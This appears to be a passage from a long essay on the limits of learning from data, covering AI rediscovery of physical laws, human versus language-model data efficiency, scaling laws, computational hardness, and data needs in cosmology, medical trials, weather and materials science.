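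Zahavy goes further and argues that large language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap, because a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors had almost no errors to learn from. This argument doesn't apply to a perfect reasoner, which already has relativity on its list and can notice that Newton's theory conflicts with Maxwell's equations. The claim also seems too strong for language models. Zahavy accepts that they could plausibly find such a contradiction in the literature, and in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, although the system also relied on ideas from the existing mathematical literature.

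### Programs that recovered known laws

Computers have been rediscovering physical laws since the 1980s, mostly from data that people had prepared for them. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins says that BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, was given data that already fitted those laws, so it never had to separate the pattern from the noise or decide what to measure.

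In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University gave a program data from a swinging pendulum. According to Science Focus, the program found the conservation of momentum and Newton's second law. Some readers of *That Alien Message* took this as support for the claim about the apple. Yudkowsky disagreed and called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

The program received measured positions and velocities instead of video. The researchers had chosen a heavy device and a short recording, so that air resistance hardly mattered, and they told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. One critic compared this to giving a machine 89 bits of a 90-bit answer and then being surprised when it finds the last one. The program found that last part much faster than a person could have by hand, but people had already done most of the narrowing of the hypothesis class.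 A learner given an uncontrolled film would have to do that narrowing alone.

Later systems had similar help. A 2018 program from MIT worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from the motion of a ball bouncing in them. Another program, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, was tested on 100 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and recovered them all. According to Deccan Herald, Udrescu and Tegmark had used the same formulas to generate the data. Each dataset therefore had the right variables and an exact formula to find.

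In a 2025 experiment, Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a general-purpose model less help. They trained it on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) reports that the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Zahavy cites the study as evidence that a model can fit its data without capturing the structure behind them.

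A lack of data probably doesn't explain this failure. A single inverse-square law fits every system and is much shorter to describe than a separate law for each. A learner with a strong enough preference for short explanations would have chosen it. The gap between this model and a perfect reasoner came from the model's prior, so better induction could close it without new observations.

### Models that have read only old books

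In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. This is a fairer test than inferring physics from a falling apple, because the model would start with roughly the evidence that Einstein had.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and it tended to imitate the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were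 connected.

We can infer little from this failure about how much a better reasoner could learn from the old evidence. One of Hla's models learned from 22 billion tokens of old text, about a thousandth or less of what a leading model uses (model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*). A different model with a later cutoff did about as well on a test of school science questions as GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). An even smaller model, trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, sometimes produced fragments about the Earth moving, but never a coherent argument for it (*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, 2026).

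A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the model. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model with a 1930 cutoff and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, since historical texts often have wrong dates or scanning errors. *A Language Model from 1913* points out that Hla's model learned to follow instructions by training on answers written by modern AI systems. Hla also trained it specifically to reason about observations that contradict the physics of its time, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which observations mattered.

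Current models trained on vast amounts of text have a similar problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave one of OpenAI's open models two competing accounts of the same evidence and asked which one reinterpreted it. For example, Einstein reinterpreted equations that Hendrik Lorentz had explained by an invisible medium called the aether. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers invented the other two. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48 per cent, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced them with neutral labels. It scored 100 per cent on the relativity case either way, because it could recognise the formula.

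*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also proposes testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. A newly invented law can't be in a model's training data, and the researchers can calculate how many observations an ideal learner would need to find it.

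## How far are people and present AI systems from the limits?

Anyone who estimates a coin's bias by counting heads is already at the limit. Nobody can calculate the limit for learning a language or a whole science, because it depends on the learner's prior and nobody knows how good a prior could be. The evidence about how far learners are from that limit is indirect. People learn some things from far less data than AI systems do, and newer training methods need less data than older ones.

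### The gap between people and language models

In a June 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person takes in about 200 million words while growing up, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses roughly 100,000 times as much text, and one trained on 200 trillion uses about a million times as much.

Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants to build systems that learn more like people do, also puts the human advantage in data efficiency at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The estimate is the company's own, and it has raised $180 million to close the gap. A rival, Core Automation, aims for models that need 100 times less data, which by that estimate would still leave people 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient.

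These ratios don't strictly measure data efficiency, because people and models don't reach the same accuracy on the same problem. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even a model as small as GPT-2 seems to predict the next word better than people can. Modern models can also answer questions on far more subjects than any one person can. People are still better at other things, such as avoiding simple blunders in unfamiliar situations.

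A rough calculation shows how much the amount of data a learner needs depends on the breadth of what it learns. During most of its training, a model gets at most about 3 bits from each token. Suppose an adult's knowledge of a language amounts to ten million bits. At 3 bits per token, learning it takes at least 3.3 million tokens, about a sixtieth of what a person hears and reads by adulthood. Now suppose a language model retains a trillion bits about the world, all of them from text. It then needs at least 330 billion tokens, more than 1,600 times the person's total, however well it learns.

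Both amounts of knowledge are guesses, and the true minimum could be much higher, because many of the bits in a text reflect only its author's phrasing. But a learner can't acquire a model's breadth of knowledge from the amount of text a person reads, so part of the gap would remain even with a perfect training method.

### Inherited knowledge, the senses and brain size

The 2026 post that objected to comparing a teenager's driving practice with a car's whole training attributes most of the gap to what people bring to a task. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that people could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People then took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two. Removing many of these cues from a related game hardly affected a learning program, which had never used them.

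Programs can also learn quickly when the task suits them. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. In Private Eye, though, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for people. The game rarely awards points, so a player who doesn't already know what to look for gets almost no feedback.

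Patel doubts that evolution accounts for the gap, because the human genome is too small to store anything like a trained model. At two bits per letter, it holds about 750 megabytes (Patel says three gigabytes), whereas leading models take up terabytes. This limits how much knowledge people can inherit, but a good learning method can be described very briefly. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. If so, people are evidence that a compact method can learn from much less data than present methods do.

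The post also argues that children take in far more than words. It estimates that the eyes send about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits to the brain by age 12, around 15 times the information in the text that a leading open model trains on. Byrnes replied that more than 99 per cent of sensory input is visual, yet people who are deafblind or were born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense directly matters. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

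This is a strong objection to counting raw bits. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* agrees that most sensory input is too repetitive to explain the gap. But it also claims that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks, which would make them a weaker example for language than for intelligence in general. A deafblind person can also still touch things, act on them and ask questions, which a model cannot do while training on a fixed collection of text.

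Asking questions is a form of active learning, which can in theory save enough data to explain the whole gap. But according to the essay, children probably don't choose their data well, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random.

The post's remaining explanation is the brain's size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), around 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest models. Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and networks with more of them usually learn more from the same data. The self-driving computer in a current Tesla can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

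### How much data would an unlimited model save?

Patel answers the argument from size with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law. It predicts a model's average log loss per token, $L$, from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ it trains on:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}.$$

$E$ is the noise floor of the text, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The second term is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little data.

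The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$. If a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and uses 1 per cent less data, the cost stays the same, the size term falls by 0.34 per cent and the data term rises by 0.28 per cent. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

$$0.34\,\frac{A}{N^{0.34}} = 0.28\,\frac{B}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. It then needs less data by a factor of

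$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5.$$

The factor does not depend on the constants $A$, $B$ and $E$, so it is the same for any training budget. A corrected fit from 2024, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, gives a factor of about 7. Patel's figure of "~10" is therefore about right for models whose training budget is divided optimally.

Companies often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers may use 2,000 tokens per parameter, where the rule recommends 20. The formula's size term is then much larger than its data term, and by the same formula an infinitely large model could match the small one with about 140 times less data. This saving is much larger than Patel's but far short of a factor of 100,000.

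The formula summarises how one kind of network performed with one training recipe, in which the network reads each text once. A different recipe could have a smaller $B$ or a larger exponent, so these results are not a lower bound on the data a learner needs.

The formula already fails for similar networks when they read the same text many times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on between 100 million and 400 million different tokens. According to the formula, less text should raise the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in their experiments the loss rose more for larger models. A formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other fitted the results much better.

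It is harder to tell whether a better method could change the exponent of 0.28. At that exponent, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text, while a learner that only has to measure a few constants can halve its excess loss by doubling the data. But text contains more to learn than a few constants. Suppose it contains an endless list of unrelated facts, and the $k$th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1.39}$. After $n$ observations, a learner has seen most facts that occur more often than about once in $n$ observations. The share of the text that depends on the other facts is proportional to $n^{-0.28}$, and because the facts are unrelated, no learner can predict them before seeing them. If real text resembles this example, the slow improvement is partly a property of the text, and a better method would reduce $B$ but not change the exponent.

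### Training on a fixed amount of text

Some researchers now fix the amount of text and increase the computation. Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as Patel estimates a person takes in while growing up. They measured each training recipe by how much text a standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

The standard recipe makes repeated passes through the text and uses a larger model if that helps, but with too many passes or parameters the model starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem with weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's parameters towards zero and so acts like a prior. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, much as a Bayesian learner averages over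 its candidates.

| Recipe | Best loss (nats per token) | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | None |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| The same idea with unlimited averaging | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows extrapolate to infinitely large models, and the last row also to infinitely many of them. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the text needed by a factor of 3.75. The saving seems to last as the amount of text grows, because the loss above the floor falls at nearly the same rate for all three recipes, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. We would expect this if the exponent depends on the text and only the constant depends on the method. However, each curve is fitted to only four amounts of text, the largest of them 1.6 billion tokens.

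Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. The combined predictions of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for the usual method after 73 billion tokens. Part of this improvement came from updating the model after smaller batches of text, so the difference is partly due to default settings that used data inefficiently.

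Data savings grew quickly in 2026. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that a group of models totaling 18 billion parameters had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. Besides averaging, the method runs the text through some of each network's layers several times.

In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the saving to 12.9 times. Its method, inspired by Solomonoff induction, combines many models instead of refining one. It saves a copy of the model after every two passes through the text. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. A small separate set of text then determines how much weight each copy gets in the final prediction.

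Learning from an earlier copy of the model adds no information about the world, since that copy learned from the same text. It helps because ordinary training leaves some of the information in the text unused. Removing this step raised the loss from 3.003 to 3.028. q0 is 12.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary training, which would need about 1.3 billion tokens to reach the loss that q0 reaches with 100 million.

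Each further saving in data takes a great deal of computation. The main version of q0 cuts the data needed by a factor of about 12, making 256 passes through the text and averaging 128 saved models for each prediction. Raising that factor to 12.9 took 960 passes. Even that version answered only 49 per cent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice school science test, where guessing gets about 25 per cent. By Patel's estimate, a nine-year-old has heard about as many words as the models' training text contains.

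Other methods have saved less, or have needed help from outside the fixed text.

- Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, added 32 rewritten versions of each document and saved 1.48 times. Instead inserting passages that explain how each part of a document leads to the next raised this to 1.80. But an existing model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, wrote the additions, so some of the saving may come from what that model had already read.
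- Xu and colleagues hid random words in the input during part of the training, which makes memorising harder. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much text.
- Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested the idea of training a model on artificial patterns before it reads any text. For the same total computation, this never beat spending everything on natural text, even when that meant rereading the same 100 million tokens. When the artificial training came on top of the usual amount, it helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion.

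Stern and colleagues also show how easily a weak baseline can exaggerate a saving. They reproduced an earlier result in which artificial patterns improved a model's predictions by about 5 per cent. When they changed the model's random starting values, it improved both with and without the artificial patterns, but it improved more without them, and the difference vanished.

If a saving of 12.9 times carried over to the largest models, it would reduce a 100,000-fold gap to about 7,800-fold. Nobody has shown that it does, and q0 used only 100 million tokens, while leading models train on at least 100,000 times as many. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* speculates that the brain gets its efficiency from a more extreme version of the same approach, with an enormous network, very strong pressure against memorising and a small, varied dataset. Kim and colleagues' results with strong weight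 decay fit this idea but close only a small part of the gap.

### When enough data is not enough

More computation can reduce the data a learner needs, but for some problems, learning from the minimum amount of data would take more computation than any learner could ever have. A statistical-computational gap is the difference between the amount of data that suffices in principle and the amount that known fast algorithms need.

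The standard example is sparse principal component analysis. Suppose a biologist measures a million genetic markers ($p$) in each person, and 300 of them ($k$) tend to vary together because of a shared cause. The others vary independently, and the biologist wants to find the 300.

In principle, about $k \log p$ people are enough, or around 4,100 here if we ignore constant factors. Picking out the right group of 300 from about $10^{1185}$ takes on the order of $k \log p$ bits of evidence. Each person provides a useful amount, because the shared cause makes the right group vary noticeably more as a group than any other. But the obvious way to use this evidence is to check every group, and no computer could check even a tiny fraction of them.

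A fast method can instead look at each marker separately. The shared cause spreads its effect over $k = 300$ markers, so each one varies only slightly more, by an amount proportional to $1/k$. As with coins, the number of observations needed to detect an effect is proportional to one over the square of its size, so the biologist needs about $k^2$, or 90,000, people. That is about 22 times the minimum, and known fast methods can't do much better.

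The evidence that every fast method needs this extra data rests on the planted clique conjecture. Among a million people, where any two are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends has about 40 members. If someone secretly picks a larger group and makes all its members friends, checking every possible group would reveal it even if it has only slightly more than 40 members, but would take far too long. Known fast methods need a group whose size is proportional to the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 here. The conjecture is that no fast method can find much smaller groups, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of people. A fast method for sparse principal component analysis that needed far fewer than $k^2$ observations would disprove the conjecture.

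The conjecture had not been refuted as of late 2026. In September, Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, found faster ways to detect small groups. In the example, a method about as fast as multiplying two large tables of numbers can find groups of about 330, whereas the best earlier method of comparable speed needed groups of about 610. Groups of 76 can also be found in principle, but finding one would take on the order of $10^{25}$ steps. All these sizes are fixed fractions of the square root, so the result does not refute the conjecture. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) based an encryption method on a strong form of the conjecture.

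Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Kunisky and Mao cite decades of failed attempts to find a fast method, along with proofs that several broad families of algorithms can't work. This is good evidence that the problem is hard, but unlike a lower bound on observations, this limit is not a theorem, so a superhuman mathematician might find a fast method that people have missed.

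The limit also applies only when the hidden group could be any 300 markers. If the biologist has reason to think the markers are adjacent on a chromosome, there are only about a million groups to check. A computer can easily check them all, and the study needs fewer people. A learner that understands the subject can therefore sometimes avoid the computational limit the same way it avoids the curse of dimensionality, by thinking of a smaller hypothesis class. If the problem has no such structure, the learner must collect the extra data or do without the answer.

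### What a limited learner can extract

An extreme case comes from programs that turn a short random key into a long, random-looking string of bits. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the string has a million. A learner with unlimited computing power could try every key, and after seeing a little more than 256 bits of the string it would usually know the right one and predict the rest. If the program is secure, a learner with realistic computing power will do no better than guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of bits. Cryptographers believe that such secure programs exist but have not proved it.

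*From Entropy to Epiplexity* builds its measure of information around this difference. The measure uses the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, among those the learner has time to run. That total is the length of the program plus the number of bits still needed to specify the data once the learner has the program. The length of the program is the epiplexity, or the structure that this learner can extract. The rest is noise for this learner, even if a more powerful one could predict it. The million digits therefore have almost no epiplexity for a limited learner.

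More computing power doesn't always increase epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how cells on a grid live and die. A learner with unlimited power needs only the rules and the starting position. A limited learner can't simulate every cell for long, but it can learn that certain patterns, called gliders, keep their shape and move across the grid. The shortcuts it needs make its description longer than the rules themselves. Chemists similarly use rules about bonds and reactions instead of solving the equations of quantum mechanics for every molecule.

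The order of the data also affects how much a limited learner learns. Language models learn better from ordinary English than from the same text in reverse, although both contain the same information. In the experiment with rewritten documents, Kim and colleagues got slightly better results by putting the original after the rewritten versions than before them. They suggest that a model learns more from working out a detailed document from a simpler version than from simplifying a detailed one. A better order could therefore save some data without adding any information.

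A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. If the loss follows the data term of the Chinchilla formula, this area grows in proportion to $D^{0.72}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model trained on ten times as much text then learns about 5.2 times as much structure, so the average amount learned per token falls by nearly half.

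Epiplexity doesn't give a minimum number of observations for any particular problem, and it doesn't distinguish useful structure from useless. A model could extract a lot of structure from a large collection of chess games and still be no better at choosing between two theories of gravity.

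## In which sciences would the limits slow a superhuman learner?

If a learner needs at least 27,000 observations, a machine that tosses coins can easily supply them, but a doctor would have serious difficulty finding 27,000 patients. Sciences differ in how much another observation costs, how long it takes and whether anyone can make it. They also differ in how much a learner can calculate from known theory instead of observing.

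### One sky

The cosmic microwave background is light left over from the early universe. Its temperature varies by about one part in 100,000 across the sky. Theories of the early universe don't predict where the hot and cold patches are, only how strong the variation is on average at each angular scale. Cosmologists label the scales with a number $\ell$, and the pattern at scale $\ell$ consists of $2\ell + 1$ independent numbers. In the standard theory, each is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the theory predicts the variance of that curve. The natural estimate of the variance is the average of the squared draws, which has a relative uncertainty of

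$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2\ell+1}}.$$

The broadest pattern that cosmologists use for this is the quadrupole ($\ell = 2$). Only five numbers describe it, so the uncertainty is $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 63 per cent. A perfect telescope would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from having only one sky to observe.

Suppose two theories predict quadrupole variances that differ by a factor of two. The five numbers provide about 1.1 bits of evidence on average if the larger variance is right and 0.7 bits if the smaller one is. The best possible test picks the wrong theory about 30 per cent of the time. Satellites have measured a quadrupole only about a fifth as large as the standard theory predicts. If the theory is right, a value that low or lower comes up by chance about 4 per cent of the time. A superintelligence could not tell from the quadrupole alone whether the theory is wrong or our sky is slightly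 unusual.

The limit is much weaker at smaller scales. At $\ell = 1{,}000$, with 2,001 numbers, the uncertainty is 3.2 per cent. If a theory specifies how the strength varies with scale and leaves only the overall strength unknown, the roughly one million numbers from $\ell = 2$ to $\ell = 1{,}000$ determine that strength to within 0.14 per cent.

There may be a partial way round the limit for the quadrupole. In 1997 Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb pointed out that clusters of galaxies scatter the background light, and that the polarisation of the scattered light depends on the quadrupole as seen from the cluster. Measuring this polarisation for many distant clusters would show how the sky looks from elsewhere. The gain is limited because those views overlap with ours, but this is an example of theorists finding a new observation when the old one could provide no more information.

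Other sciences also have only one history to study. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since 1945, so an economist who records whether each one followed a rise in interest rates gets at most about a dozen bits. The economist can also study millions of firms and households in each recession, but they all faced the same interest rates at the same time, so they are not millions of independent tests of what interest rates do.

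### Medical trials

Doctors can usually find more patients, at a price. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and the drug improves the outcome by 0.1 standard deviations. With $n$ patients in each group, or arm, the variance of the estimated difference is $2/n$, in units of the outcome's variance. By the usual convention, a trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which gives

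$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{0.1^2} = 1{,}568.$$

Much of the variation in patients' outcomes has nothing to do with the drug, and a learner can predict some of it from their age, medical history and test results. If it makes these predictions before the trial starts and subtracts them from the outcomes, only the unpredicted variation counts as noise. Predictions that explain half the variance halve the number of patients needed. A better endpoint (the outcome that the trial measures) can reduce that number more, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

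| Trial design | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,568 |
| The same, with predictions that explain 25 per cent of the variance | 1,176 |
| The same, with predictions that explain 50 per cent of the variance | 784 |
| Endpoint with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 392 |
| That endpoint, with predictions that explain 50 per cent of the variance | 196 |

If a condition is lasting and the drug's effects wear off, each patient can take both the drug and the placebo at different times. If two measurements of the same patient have a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs about 314 patients in total instead of 3,136.

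A superhuman biologist might also predict the drug's effect from its chemistry. If such predictions are typically wrong by 0.05 standard deviations, each gives as much information as a trial with 800 patients per arm. This would roughly halve the size of the original trial. But measuring the typical error requires trials of other drugs.

Better endpoints carry a similar risk. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and irregular heartbeats predicted death. When researchers ran a trial with deaths as the endpoint, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on the placebo. A trial that counted irregular heartbeats instead would have been smaller and quicker, but it would have reached the wrong conclusion. A superhuman learner might be better at judging which substitute endpoints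 to trust, but it would still need some data on deaths to know.

The data needed to detect rare harms is harder to reduce. If a drug causes a distinctive reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 treated patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single case. If the same reaction also happens to 1 untreated person in 10,000, so that the drug doubles the rate, the trial needs about 235,000 patients in each arm. Predicting outcomes helps little unless the learner can predict who will have the reaction. Suppose it works out that only people with a certain gene variant are at risk, and that 1 person in 100 carries it. The rate among carriers is then 1 in 100, so a trial needs only about 300 treated carriers for the same chance of seeing a case of the distinctive reaction. This kind of insight seems likely to reduce the data needed more than anything else in medicine, but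 it depends on such a variant existing.

### Weather and other chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error starts at $\delta$ and grows in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, it reaches an unacceptable size $\Delta$ after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by $\ln 10/\lambda$, however good the measurements already were. An example is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles every day and loses its whole-number part. Any error also doubles daily, so a forecaster who knows the starting value to within a thousandth can predict the number about ten days ahead, and each tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days. If the improvement comes from averaging more readings of the same kind, each extra 3.3 days requires 100 times as many readings.

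Each further gain in the precision of a weather forecast's starting conditions probably extends the forecast by less than the one before. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this happens because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If the first tenfold gain added five days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total gain could never exceed ten days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting current errors in the starting conditions tenfold would add up to five days to forecasts of everyday weather, and much less to forecasts of thunderstorms.

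Machine learning has greatly reduced the computation needed for weather forecasting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Aardvark Weather, a system that replaced the whole chain of conventional forecasting calculations. Reducing computation doesn't change how fast errors grow in the atmosphere, but a 2025 result from Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim seems to challenge the limit directly. They adjusted the starting conditions they gave GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days, about twice the usual estimate of the limit.

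Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim chose the starting conditions by checking them against the weather that followed. Hindsight helps greatly in a chaotic system. In the doubling example, someone who follows the number for 20 days and then measures it to within a thousandth can work out where it started to within about a billionth. The adjusted conditions also seem to have corrected faults in GraphCast, not just measurement errors, since they cut the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather misses the fast early growth of very small errors, so such a model could make the weather look predictable for ever. Vonich and Hakim's work suggests that better estimates of today's weather would extend forecasts, but it doesn't show that forecasts can reach indefinitely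 far ahead.

How much this limit matters depends on the timescale. Planetary orbits are also chaotic, but Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to only 150 metres in ten million years. After 100 million years, the error is 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun. Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by about ten million years, which is enough for any practical purpose.

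Chaos limits only the prediction of particular events, so a learner can still predict averages, such as how much warmer summer will be than winter. Chaos may even make a system's underlying law easier to learn, because a small error in the law soon causes a noticeable error in the predictions.

### Where theory can replace observation

Chemists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, so in principle a learner with enough computing power could calculate the properties of a new compound without making it. A simulation adds no information to the theory and measurements behind it, but that hardly matters when the theory is as well tested as quantum mechanics. Computing power is the scarce resource, and a better reasoner can use it more efficiently.

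Stanford HAI finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, and not in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. The record so far therefore only partly supports the idea that AI does best where theory is strong. Present systems seem to depend more on learned priors than on calculating from first principles. A superhuman learner might rely more on first principles, but there's little sign of this yet.

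Simulation can also show that a material would be stable without showing how to make it. *Material Discovery Bench*, a mid-2026 test by the start-up Discovered Materials, asked seven AI models to find materials that conduct heat but not electricity, which would make it possible to stack computer chips without overheating them. All seven found new materials that were stable according to approximate quantum calculations, and the best model averaged four per run. Only one material from any of the models had a plausible synthesis route. The equations for a finished crystal are much easier to solve than those for the furnace, impurities and competing reactions involved in making it, so someone still has to do laboratory experiments.

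### What AI laboratories have achieved

The best-known automated laboratory for new materials is A-Lab, which mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify what it has made. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives its amended record as 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues questioned the automated X-ray analysis, partly because it neglected disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal. A published correction leaves four of the compounds inconclusive. The robots' speed didn't help here, because an ordered new compound and a disordered known one can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and more of the same measurements won't distinguish them.

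One way automated laboratories deal with lower bounds is to make observations so easy to collect that the number hardly matters. Rainbow, a system of four robotic modules covered in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals to find good recipes for six colours, about 600 per colour.

A learner can also manage with few observations by interpreting each one well. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), language models ran a laboratory that grows thin films of lithium cobalt oxide. The agents kept a written account of how the process works and revised it after each experiment. In 18 experiments they found that the film crystallises abruptly above a threshold temperature and grows best between 650 and 690 °C. This was a single campaign, and the hypothesis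 class was small because one variable dominated and chemists know the material well. In an August 2026 paper on laboratory work with Google's Gemini, three materials grew at the first attempt, because knowledge from earlier chemistry replaced the trials that a search would have needed.

Protein design gives a better idea of the numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to bind to five targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs bound (10.9 per cent), including at least one for every target. Specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. Allowing only for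 sampling error, OpenAI's rate is between about 8 and 15 per cent, so the gap probably isn't due to chance, but the two groups may have counted successes differently.

If each design has the same independent chance of binding, a laboratory must test 26 designs at OpenAI's success rate to be 95 per cent sure of at least one success, and 15 at RFdiffusion's. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to test about 3,000. Raising the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 therefore saves thousands of tests, while raising it from 1 in 10 to certainty would save only about 25. The success rate was much higher in a second round of tests, in which GPT-6 models changed parts of antibodies that already bound to their targets, so most of the answer was already known from existing data. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 still bound, as did 179 of 272 fragments of therapeutic antibodies.

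A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. A trial has to establish whether it helps patients and whether it harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and the number of patients needed is the same whoever designed the protein.

### Delay, cost and labour

Statistical limits are only one reason why experiments are slow. If the trial with 3,136 patients recruits 100 a month and follows each for two years, it takes about 55 months. Halving the number of patients through better predictions cuts this to 40 months, while recruiting ten times as fast, with more money and staff, cuts it to 27. Doing both cuts it only to 26, because the two years of follow-up remain. A superhuman statistician would help this trial less than a large budget would, and a trusted endpoint that doctors could measure after three months would help more than either.

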